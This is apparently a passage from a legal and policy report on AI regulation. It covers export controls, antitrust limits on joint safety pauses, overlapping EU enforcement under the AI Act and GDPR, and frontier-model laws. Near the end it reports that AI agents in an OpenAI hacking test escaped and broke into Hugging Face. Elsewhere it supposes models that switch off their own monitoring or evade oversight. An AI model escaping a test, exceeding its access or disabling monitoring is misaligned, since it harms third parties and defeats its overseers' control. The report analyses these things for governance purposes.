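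Foreign developers also limit what US controls can achieve. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, so a customer who loses access to an American model may switch to a Chinese one.

China has controlled some AI exports since August 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms, such as the one that chooses videos on TikTok, to its published catalogue of restricted technologies, which companies need a licence to export. Every developer can at least read the rules in a published list, while Lutnick's letter bound only one company.

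### Military and national security uses in the EU

In the June case, officials had power over a civilian product on national security grounds. In the EU's AI Act, national security instead limits the law's reach, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor.

The word "exclusively" matters most. The Act's ban on live face recognition by police does not apply if an intelligence agency scans a football crowd only to find suspected foreign agents, but it does apply if the police then use the same cameras to find pickpockets. A developer that sells one general-purpose model to both an army and the public also keeps its duties for that model. But the state usually decides which purpose to claim, and secrecy can make the claim hard for others to check.

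The EU's main data protection laws, the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, also exclude national security activities, so people have to rely on national constitutions, laws on intelligence services and the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to privacy and free expression after police used face recognition to identify and arrest him. Armed forces must also follow the laws of war, and most European states are bound by treaty to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it.

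The exclusion does not create a protective gap, because it displaces none of these laws. The person in the crowd has the same rights against the intelligence agency as before the AI Act, but gains nothing from the Act's ban.

Export law still applies to companies that sell surveillance software abroad. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, national authorities can tell an exporter that it needs permission to sell software that isn't on the EU's control list because the buyer may use it for internal repression. The procedure resembles a US "is informed" letter, but it can protect people in the buyer's country as well as the security of the exporter's country.

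## Competition law and cooperation on AI safety

An AI developer that delays a model to test it for longer may lose customers to rivals that don't wait. If all the developers agree to wait, none loses customers this way, but customers wait longer for better products. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) generally bans rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. It can therefore obstruct cooperation on safety, and a future AI law could weaken competition law.

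### The American and European tests

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not break it. Courts treat agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal per se, which means the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also improved competition, but they still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have done the same. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their loss.

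Safety is a weak defence under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. AI developers who defended a pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

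Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, including those that limit "technical development". It exempts an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts only what is necessary and leaves substantial competition. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine makers to drop their least efficient models, partly because lower pollution benefited everyone. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Companies can therefore defend an agreement on safety grounds more easily under EU law than under US law, provided that the agreement raises standards.

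### Three kinds of cooperation

Suppose the same trick makes three companies' models explain how to attack a water plant, and a researcher at one company discovers this and warns the other two. US courts would judge the warning under the rule of reason, and it should pass because each company remains free to decide how to respond. EU law should allow it too. Either conclusion could change if the researchers also discussed prices or launch dates. ProMarket argues, however, that a standing alliance of large companies that share sensitive information risks violating section 1 of the Sherman Act.

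Companies may hold back even when sharing is probably legal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter clearly beneficial cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes congressional testimony by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meserole said that because of antitrust concerns, members had not even discussed how to counter the distillation of their models. The article, written by people who helped shape a bill on the subject, acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. But the testimony is specific and concerns a threat that all the members want to stop.

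A shared testing standard carries more risk. Developers might agree on one test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The rule of reason would normally apply, but companies can use standards to exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court held that they had no immunity from antitrust law. An AI test that cost $10 million to run could also exclude small developers. The Commission's guidelines generally accept a standard if anyone can help write it, the process is transparent, access is on fair terms and compliance is voluntary. Voluntary compliance limits the standard's value for safety, since a reckless developer could ignore the test. A promise by every developer not to release a model that fails would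 protect the public better, but it would be much closer to an agreement to restrict output.

Of the three agreements, a pause in training carries the most legal risk for the companies. If four leading developers agreed to train nothing larger than their current models for six months, a court could well treat this as a per se violation. The developers would argue that courts reserve per se treatment for familiar kinds of restraint and have never judged a safety pause. Even if they won that point, they would still face the *Professional Engineers* decision under the rule of reason. A two-week delay to fix a flaw shared by all their models would be easier to defend, because it would be short and tied to a specific defect. In Europe, the reference to technical development makes a six-month pause look like a restriction by object, and the developers would have to prove that it met all the conditions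 for an exemption.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of paid subscriptions, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide.

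The plaintiffs also rely on a July statement by senior employees of several AI companies, which acknowledged the pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Accepting such requests concedes little, because US law generally protects joint lobbying.

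The subscribers' main difficulty is proving that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, because rivals can behave alike without one. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. That statement and the public replies to an essay are evidence of contact, but neither is a promise to train or release models more slowly. The subscribers would also have to prove that they lost something, which means estimating how good the chatbots would otherwise have become. The case is at an early stage, and the nationwide class is only a proposal.

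### Whether developers need a waiver

In his essay, Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. Altman is probably right about vulnerability reports and most testing standards. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But Amodei wanted to coordinate the pace of development, which carries much greater legal risk.

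A waiver from the federal agencies alone would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, because it would have bound only those agencies. Informal encouragement from officials would not help either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that said officials had known about and approved of their scheme. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, offers a stronger defence. It protects companies that carry out a government-approved voluntary agreement, but the government would have to decide that a safety pause serves national defence.

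| Route | Protection against federal enforcers | Protection against private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance, or a letter about a specific plan | Good in practice, while it stands | None |
| Notifying the government of a joint research venture | The rule of reason applies | The rule of reason applies, with single damages instead of triple |
| Approved agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence | A defence |
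| Bill by Senators Schiff and Banks | A defence, with some exceptions | A defence, if the companies prove their purpose |

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts in November 2026 whether an agreement to slow the rollout of AI needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited *Professional Engineers* and objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination would otherwise lead down a slippery slope.

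The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and are preparing new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). This gives them an opportunity to provide guidance on AI safety cooperation. Guidance would reassure a researcher who wants to report a flaw, but it would do less for companies considering a pause, since their customers could still sue.

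The Trump administration has been hostile to an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. Ferguson, who was giving a personal opinion, fears that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let established companies stop competing with one another. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar response in October. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also reject the request and call it "a ruse".

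### What the proposed exemption would remove

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption in July, before Amodei's essay. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that share information about serious AI security risks or agree to delay or limit a model because of them. These risks include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, foreign theft of models and AI that escapes human control, but not harm to children from chatbots. Office of Senator Banks (2026) quotes a Google executive who supports the bill.

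Companies planning a joint delay would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand but would not need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall. A similar amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also require notice to the Federal Trade Commission.

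Suppose four developers notify the department and pause for a year because their models can switch off their own monitoring. Subscribers who kept paying full price for ageing models would have no antitrust claim if the companies proved that this was why they paused. Congress would be accepting that protective gap deliberately, in return for protection against a much worse harm. But the bill makes the gap larger than necessary, because it sets no maximum length for a delay and keeps the companies' notice secret. Its clause ruling out price-fixing and boycotts covers only the sharing of information, not joint delays. Companies that used a delay to raise prices should still fail the test of purpose, but extending the clause to joint delays would remove any doubt.

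Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. No such exemption was in force when the Chamber surveyed the experts in November.

### When regulation displaces antitrust claims

Congress can also weaken antitrust law without writing an exemption, because courts sometimes reject antitrust claims in industries that have their own regulator. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to share its local telephone network with rivals. Verizon filled their orders badly and paid $13 million after regulators intervened. A New York law firm that bought phone service from one rival then sued Verizon under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers monopolies.

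The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The Court agreed that the 1996 Act's antitrust saving clause preserved existing antitrust claims. But antitrust law had rarely required a company to help its rivals, and the Court saw little reason to extend it when regulators were already dealing with the problem.

*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) went further, because it concerned agreements between competitors. Investors accused ten banks of jointly forcing people who wanted shares in new technology companies to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court held that securities law ruled out the antitrust claim. It considered whether a regulator had power over the conduct, whether it used that power, whether the two bodies of law might produce conflicting requirements, and whether the conduct was central to what securities law regulates. The Court blocked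 the claim even though it assumed that securities law also banned the conduct.

*Credit Suisse* should not help the AI companies against their subscribers today, because no federal regulator supervises the pace of AI development. The FRONTIER Act would probably not change this, since its duties concern disclosure, audits and incident reports. An agency with the power to approve pauses could change this. If it approved a three-month pause and the developers secretly agreed to pause for nine, the agency might fine them, but a court following *Credit Suisse* could refuse subscribers any damages, even for the six unapproved months.

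A saving clause that names antitrust law, like the one in the 1996 Act, should prevent this. *Trinko* would be a much smaller obstacle, since the subscribers allege an agreement between rivals, which antitrust law has covered from the start. A general clause preserving other remedies might not be enough. The securities statutes had such clauses, but the Court in *Credit Suisse* still barred the investors' claim. Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, thought the clauses should have saved it.

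### Europe's approach to overlapping laws

EU courts are less willing to let regulation displace competition law. In *Deutsche Telekom* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld a fine for prices that squeezed out rivals, although the German telecoms regulator had approved the company's charges. The company could have raised its retail prices to avoid the squeeze, so the regulator's approval was no defence.

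A breach of another law can support a competition case. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining its users' data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other websites without proper consent. Meta, Facebook's parent company, argued that only data protection authorities could apply the GDPR. In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may find a GDPR breach if this is necessary to decide whether a dominant company has abused its position. The competition authority must consult the data protection authorities and cannot contradict a decision they have already made.

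The same reasoning could apply to the AI Act, although no court has decided this. If a dominant developer gained an advantage by skipping the Act's risk assessments, a competition authority might treat the breach as part of an abuse of dominance. The Act already requires national authorities to report relevant information to competition authorities once a year.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 regulates "gatekeepers", companies that control very large digital services, without requiring proof that they have abused their power. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' in its search results. The Act lists ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants, but not chatbots or AI models as such.

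The Digital Markets Act covers AI that a gatekeeper builds into a listed service. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that its own Gemini uses. The Act still does not appear to cover standalone chatbots. Graux and colleagues found in 2025 that the Commission had not designated any AI system under the Act. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine in August 2026 was under the Digital Services Act and does not carry over. The Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper only if its service has had enough users for three financial years, and ChatGPT added web search only in late 2024. The Commission could designate ChatGPT sooner after a market investigation, or try to classify it as a virtual assistant.

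Suppose ChatGPT began recommending a hotel-booking service that OpenAI owned ahead of better offers. A rival booking site could not use the Digital Markets Act's ban on favouring one's own products. It could complain under Article 102 of the EU treaty, which bans abuse of a dominant position, but the competition authority would first have to prove that OpenAI was dominant. The Commission's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service took fourteen years, from 2010 to 2024, and a remedy that slow might come too late to save the booking site's business. This would not be a protective gap, however, because the site would have the same rights as it had before the Digital Markets Act.

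## Overlapping duties and divided enforcement

A company that runs one AI system in Europe may have to answer to competition, data protection and AI authorities at once, and give each a different document about the same risk. Two studies map these overlaps in EU law.

Graux and colleagues compared the AI Act with the GDPR, the EU's main data, platform and cybersecurity laws, and the general framework for product safety. They found that many duties are reasonable individually but together often produce duplicated, inconsistent or unclear requirements for the same company. The European Parliament's industry committee commissioned the study with a competitive European AI industry in mind. Its research questions cover how overlaps hold industry back and how to reduce unnecessary burdens, but not whether people gain or lose protection. By that standard, a second check that catches what the first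 one missed counts only as a burden, and a harm that no law covers is easy to overlook because it puts no burden on any company.

Law professor Philipp Hacker reached a similar conclusion in a study for the Bertelsmann Foundation. According to heise online's *AI regulation*, he finds the AI Act "insufficiently coordinated" with other digital laws and with the rules for finance, medicine and cars. He recommends linking the laws more closely and cites the Act's clause on banks' quality management as an example that already works, though that clause relies on rules written mainly to protect solvency. Both studies appeared before the Act's high-risk duties applied, so they could compare what the laws require but not how companies and authorities behave under them.

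### Two assessments of one system

Graux and colleagues list impact assessments first among the AI Act's overlaps with the GDPR. Both laws require some organisations to write down what could go wrong before they start.

| | Data protection impact assessment (GDPR) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk | Public bodies and private providers of public services, for most Annex III systems; anyone using AI to assess creditworthiness or price life or health insurance |
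| When the duty starts | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 |
| What it covers | Whether the data use is necessary and proportionate, the risks to people, and safeguards | How and how often the organisation will use the system, whom it may harm and how, human oversight, and complaints |
| Who receives it | The data protection authority, if it asks or if a high risk remains | Normally the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces most of the AI Act |
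| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Each member state sets its own |

*A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) reports that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said an organisation that needs a fundamental rights assessment most likely needs a data protection assessment too, but that one needing a data protection assessment does not necessarily need the other. A hotel chain that ranks job applicants with AI, for example, needs only the data protection assessment, because it is a private company that provides no public service.

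A town council that uses AI to decide how many hours of home help disabled residents receive needs both a fundamental rights assessment and a data protection assessment. Under the original Article 27(4) of the AI Act, the fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" any data protection assessment that already met part of the duty. The 2026 amendment lets the council refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in. This saves work because both documents have to describe the software, the residents it affects and the safeguards against mistakes. Graux and colleagues had suggested that authorities recognise one assessment for the purposes of the other. The amendment does not go that far, so the council must still cover whatever the data protection assessment left out.

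The council can miss a risk if it assumes that the earlier document covered everything. Suppose its data protection officer rated the risk as low because the records were accurate and secure. The software gives fewer hours of care to residents who live with a relative, and one resident's daughter has to leave her job to care for him. The GDPR's idea of risk is broad enough to include her, but an officer checking for leaks and inaccurate records may never think of her. Article 27 explicitly requires the council to identify which groups of people the system is likely to affect.

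Conversely, a fundamental rights assessment can miss data protection risks. The AI Office's draft template for these assessments follows the structure of Article 27(1), according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. That article doesn't require the council to assess whether it needs the data. If staff filled in only this template, nobody might question why the software reads each resident's full medical history. The EDPB published its own draft template for data protection assessments in April, according to Reed Smith's *One template to rule them all* (2026), so an organisation that wants a single document will have to combine the two.

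Cross-references create a smaller problem. The council must notify the market surveillance authority of its results, but if it writes only "see section 4 of our data protection assessment", the authority has to ask for a document that the council may never have sent to anyone. The council can avoid this by copying the section into the notification.

Neither law guarantees that an official reads the assessment. Under the GDPR, an organisation that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority, which normally has eight weeks to reply. Other assessments stay in the organisation's files unless the authority requests them. The AI Act requires results to be sent to an authority more often, but it sets no deadline for a response and lets the council go ahead before receiving a reply. Parliament had wanted a more demanding assessment. Its 2023 version required a detailed plan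 for reducing the harms and an account of the risks to marginalised people, according to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*.

### How a complaint can fall between four enforcers

Suppose that in 2028 an AI company sells a hiring tool built on its own language model, and a Portuguese hotel chain uses it. The tool marks down applicants over fifty. The AI Office supervises the tool's maker, and Portugal's market surveillance authority supervises the hotel chain. The data protection authority can examine how the chain uses applicants' data, and an equality body can help people who suffer discrimination.

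It is quite possible that none of them will act. The data protection authority may regard this as a discrimination case, while the equality body has no documents showing how the tool works. The market surveillance authority can find the pattern in the hotel's logs but has no power over the tool's maker. The AI Office has that power but may never learn that a few receptionists were rejected. This is an example of Buzbee's regulatory commons, with the added difficulty that the body with the evidence is not the one with power over the maker.

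The European Union widened this separation with its 2026 amendment. The original AI Act already let the AI Office supervise systems whose maker had also developed the underlying model. The amendment makes this role expressly exclusive and extends it to systems built on a model from another company in the same group, and to AI that forms part of a very large platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise several categories, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise deployers outside the maker's group, such as the hotel chain.

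A Portuguese official who suspects the tool's maker must therefore ask the AI Office to assess the matter. Under Article 75(2a), the request needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons", which may be hard to supply without access to the maker's records. The AI Office then has four months to say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. Article 75a(2) also lets an authority send a request if it merely has reason to suspect a breach, but sets no deadline for a reply. If the AI Office declines, Portugal cannot enforce the Act against the maker. It can act only against the hotel chain, and hotels elsewhere may keep using the tool.

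There are good reasons for giving the AI Office this role. Without it, 27 national authorities could each wait for the others to act on a tool sold in all their countries, and few of them will have staff who can examine a large language model. The AI Office can also fine a maker for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to that maker, whereas the Act's general list of finable duties omits some. But making the role exclusive gives up the main advantage Buzbee saw in a regulatory floor, which is that other bodies remain free to act.

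How well this works depends heavily on staff and money. The amendment requires adequate resources for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's annual budget. Graux and colleagues doubted that a unit inside the Commission, without its own legal personality or protected funds, would be independent and capable enough. The AI Office can at least recover its costs from companies that break the rules. Its detailed procedures for cases against AI systems were still in draft in November 2026. That month, the Future of Life Institute broadly supported them in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) but asked for stronger protection for outsiders who provide information.

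### What fundamental rights bodies can find out

Article 77 of the AI Act is meant to help bodies such as the equality body in the hotel case. In its original form, it let authorities that enforce fundamental rights law request the documents companies keep under the Act about Annex III systems. If the documents did not show whether a breach had occurred, these authorities could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, points out that the market surveillance authority also had to inform and cooperate with fundamental rights bodies when it identified a risk to those rights.

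Under the amendment, a fundamental rights body must now send its request to the market surveillance authority, which obtains the material from the company if it doesn't already have it. But the body can now ask for information as well as documents, and the article no longer limits requests to Annex III systems. The body and the authority must also help each other, and an equality body with two lawyers and no engineers may do better with a technical authority's help than by writing to a software company on its own.

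But the new route adds a step that can fail. The market surveillance authority must respond "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline, and discrimination claims often have short ones. The amendment preserves any power a body has under other laws to question companies directly. Data protection authorities have strong powers to do this. Equality bodies have traditionally had weaker ones, although EU directives from 2024 require member states to give them effective access to the information they need to establish discrimination. A protective gap would open for a body that had relied on the original Article 77 because its own law gave it too little power to question companies.

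The hotel case raises a further difficulty because the AI Office supervises the maker. Article 77 requires market surveillance authorities to share information needed to enforce other EU laws. The AI Office has the same role as such an authority for the systems it supervises, but Article 75a(8) allows the information it collects when investigating them to be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The equality body could argue that this purpose includes sharing evidence under Article 77. The maker would reply that it does not cover a discrimination suit. If the maker won, the AI Office could hold proof of age discrimination that the equality body could not use in court.

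Some EU member states have also been slow to designate their authorities, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), governments were still discussing the appointment of market surveillance authorities in November 2026.

For now, a missing authority matters mainly for the Act's prohibitions, which already apply. If a call centre illegally uses AI to read its employees' emotions in a country with no AI authority, nobody there can fine it under the Act. The data protection authority can still act, so the employees are no worse off than before the Act. Most of the documents that Article 77 covers will not exist until the high-risk duties start. If a country still had no working authority then, its equality body would have lost its direct route to the company, and the new route through the authority would not work.

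### Whether a small fine can block a large one

The hotel chain could also face two enforcers instead of none. Suppose the market surveillance authority fines it €20,000 for letting the tool reject people without proper human oversight. Two years later, the data protection authority wants to fine it €2 million because the same rejections broke the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The chain would invoke *ne bis in idem*, the rule in Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that nobody should be tried or punished twice for the same offence. The rule covers administrative fines that are severe or punitive enough to be criminal in nature.

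The Court of Justice set out the modern test in two judgments on the same day. In *bpost* (2022), Belgium's postal regulator had fined the national postal company €2.3 million over its discount system, and a court had annulled the fine. The competition authority had meanwhile fined the company €37.4 million over the same discounts. The Court held that two proceedings concern the same offence if the facts are identical, whatever each law calls it. But both proceedings can still be lawful if the laws pursue different legitimate aims and clear rules make the double proceedings foreseeable. The authorities must also coordinate and act within a short time of each other, and the combined penalties must fit the seriousness of the conduct.

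*Nordzucker* (2022) concerned a sugar cartel that Germany had already punished and Austria wanted to punish too. Both authorities were enforcing the ban on cartels, so the Court saw no separate aim that could justify a second punishment. Austria could proceed only if the German decision had not already covered the cartel's effects in Austria.

Under these tests, the size of the fine that becomes final first doesn't matter. In *Volkswagen Group Italia* (2023), Italy had fined Volkswagen €5 million over its diesel engines before Germany fined it €1 billion. The German fine became final first, and the Court held that it could block the Italian one, partly because the authorities had not coordinated. The same reasoning applies when the smaller fine becomes final first.

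The data protection authority in the hotel case could reasonably defend its larger fine. The AI Act and the GDPR have different aims, and a company can foresee fines under both because Article 99(7) of the AI Act requires authorities to take account of fines under other laws for the same conduct. The weak point in this defence is that the authority went two years without contacting the market surveillance authority. If it had done so at the start, the larger fine would be much safer from challenge. A first fine for something else, such as failing to keep logs, would probably not block the larger fine, because the facts would differ.

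A case in which two national authorities enforced the AI Act itself would be closer to *Nordzucker*. If Portugal's fine covered only applicants to Portuguese hotels, Spain could still punish the chain for what happened in Spanish ones. If it covered applicants to hotels in both countries, a lenient Portuguese fine could prevent a stricter Spanish one. The AI Office's exclusive role avoids this problem for the makers it supervises.

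Recital 15 of the 2026 amendment addresses double punishment only for the new bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Where an AI Act penalty is criminal in nature and criminal law punishes the same conduct, member states must respect the rule against double punishment. If an authority fined a man €3,000 for making fake nude pictures of a colleague, for example, he might argue that the fine barred a later prosecution. The authority should therefore consult the prosecutor first and usually let the criminal case go ahead. Because this gives the authority a lawful reason to wait, someone has to make sure that the prosecutor isn't waiting too.

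Under recital 32, enforcers of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act should exchange views regularly and take account of each other's fines when they deal with AI in very large platforms and search engines. This fits the coordination that *bpost* requires. But each enforcer still needs the company's consent to use the other's information, so a company can make coordination harder by refusing and later complain that the enforcers coordinated too little.

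### Guidelines for working together

Authorities can prevent many of these failures by talking to each other early. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, are the most complete model so far. Under these guidelines, data protection authorities, the Commission and the national coordinators for the Digital Services Act should consult each other whenever one of them has to judge whether a company's conduct complies with a law that another enforces. The guidelines extend the duty the Court of Justice laid down in the Facebook case to a new pair of laws, citing the risk of double punishment as one reason.

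The EDPB received 33 responses to its first draft of the guidelines, more than half of them from companies and business associations (EDPB, 2026). The four public authorities that replied wanted legal certainty, practical cooperation and no conflicting enforcement. The guidelines are limited as a model because the EDPB adopted them alone, which gives them less weight with the Commission and the national coordinators, whose cooperation they depend on.

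Joint guidelines avoid that weakness, and the Commission and the EDPB have already drafted some on the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR. Their cooperation on a live case is more informative. In April 2026 the Commission asked the EDPB to comment on planned measures that would make Alphabet, Google's parent company, share search data with rival search engines. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), replied within three weeks. The annex to her letter stressed that the GDPR still applied in full to the people whose data appear in searches, and urged the Commission to monitor whether the anonymisation worked in practice. The Commission received this advice before its decision, while it could still change the measures.

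The Commission and the EDPB are also preparing joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR. Roccia reported in June 2026 that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year, but neither body appears to have published a draft by early December. The guidelines should cover transparency, bias detection and risk assessments, and may confirm that one document can serve as both impact assessments. They would be most useful to the town council if they included a worked example showing which questions each law adds. They could also explain whom authorities should contact when they receive a complaint like the one from the rejected hotel applicants. But they cannot restore Portugal's power over the tool's maker or override the limit on how others may use the AI Office's evidence, because the regulation itself imposes both restrictions.

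## What the layers of law do for the most advanced AI models

A frontier model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it, before anyone outside the company can use it. The laws written for these models mainly require developers to publish documents, report incidents and, in some places, hire auditors. They leave compensation for harm to older law.

### Duties on frontier developers

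The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely follow California's approach, as does the Great American AI Act, a federal draft that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years.

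| Law | Published safety framework | Outside audit | Reports of serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary where necessary, under a voluntary code | None, though the code normally expects outside evaluators | "Without undue delay" |
| California SB 53 | Yes | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | None | Within 72 hours |
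| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Every year from 2028 | Required, with California's definition of an incident |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, with federal minimum standards | Twice a year for the largest developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) | Similar to the state laws |

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers between two and fifteen days to report an incident, depending on the harm. The EU also has by far the largest fines. A developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could owe up to $600 million, while the maximum is $1 million per violation under SB 53 and $1 million for a first violation in New York. None of the four enacted laws lets victims sue for damages.

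The whistleblower rule in California's SB 53 covers only employees whose job involves managing catastrophic risks. General employment law in New York and Illinois already protects almost any employee who reports a substantial danger to public health or safety. A federal law that displaced only AI-specific statutes would therefore take more protection away from employees in California than from those in New York or Illinois.

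The federal draft's framework, which Bullock considers the best so far, would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for the documents that developers publish. The draft would also give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and turn it into a regulator. Bullock argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, only the federal government could handle it, and that no government can build the expertise to do so in a few months.

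The draft also has a weakness in enforcement. The new regulator could penalise a developer that refused to hire an auditor, but it might have no clear power over one that hired an auditor and ignored the findings.

Bullock still expects the draft to do more harm than good because of the state laws it would block, including child safety rules that it would not replace. This seems right, because the benefits depend on the Commerce Department using its new powers, while the bar on state laws would apply either way. Bullock notes that Lutnick, who heads the department, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

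### Models that never leave the company

Developers are usually the first to use their own models, and may use them without the safeguards they add for the public. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect companies' internal models to be more capable than their public ones most of the time. They think the difference may grow as AI speeds up AI research.

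EU product rules normally apply once a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. On the narrow reading, a developer therefore has no duties under the Act for a model it has not yet released.

On the wide reading, the duties begin during training. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that arise from a model's "development" as well as its use, and the European Commission's guidelines treat everything from the first large training run onwards as part of one model's life. The two articles are easiest to reconcile if releasing a model in the EU triggers the duties and the duties then also cover how the company built it. A research model that the company never releases would still be outside the Act.

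Recital 97 complicates this by saying that the duties should not apply to a model that a developer uses for purely internal processes that are not essential to a service for others and don't affect people's rights. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to check every answer its public chatbot gives. The AI Office could argue that this use is essential to the chatbot, so the Act covers the model. The developer would reply that a recital about an exception cannot create a duty.

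California's SB 53 is clearer. It applies once a developer starts training a frontier model. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. This adds to general law, which doesn't require a company to tell anyone what it is running on its own computers. But the summaries may not reach everyone who needs them. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting how officials share what they learn about internal use, since the federal government would usually lead the response to a national security risk.

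### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents built on its models could hack. Hundreds of the agents escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for help with the test.

| Law | Who could owe a duty | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|
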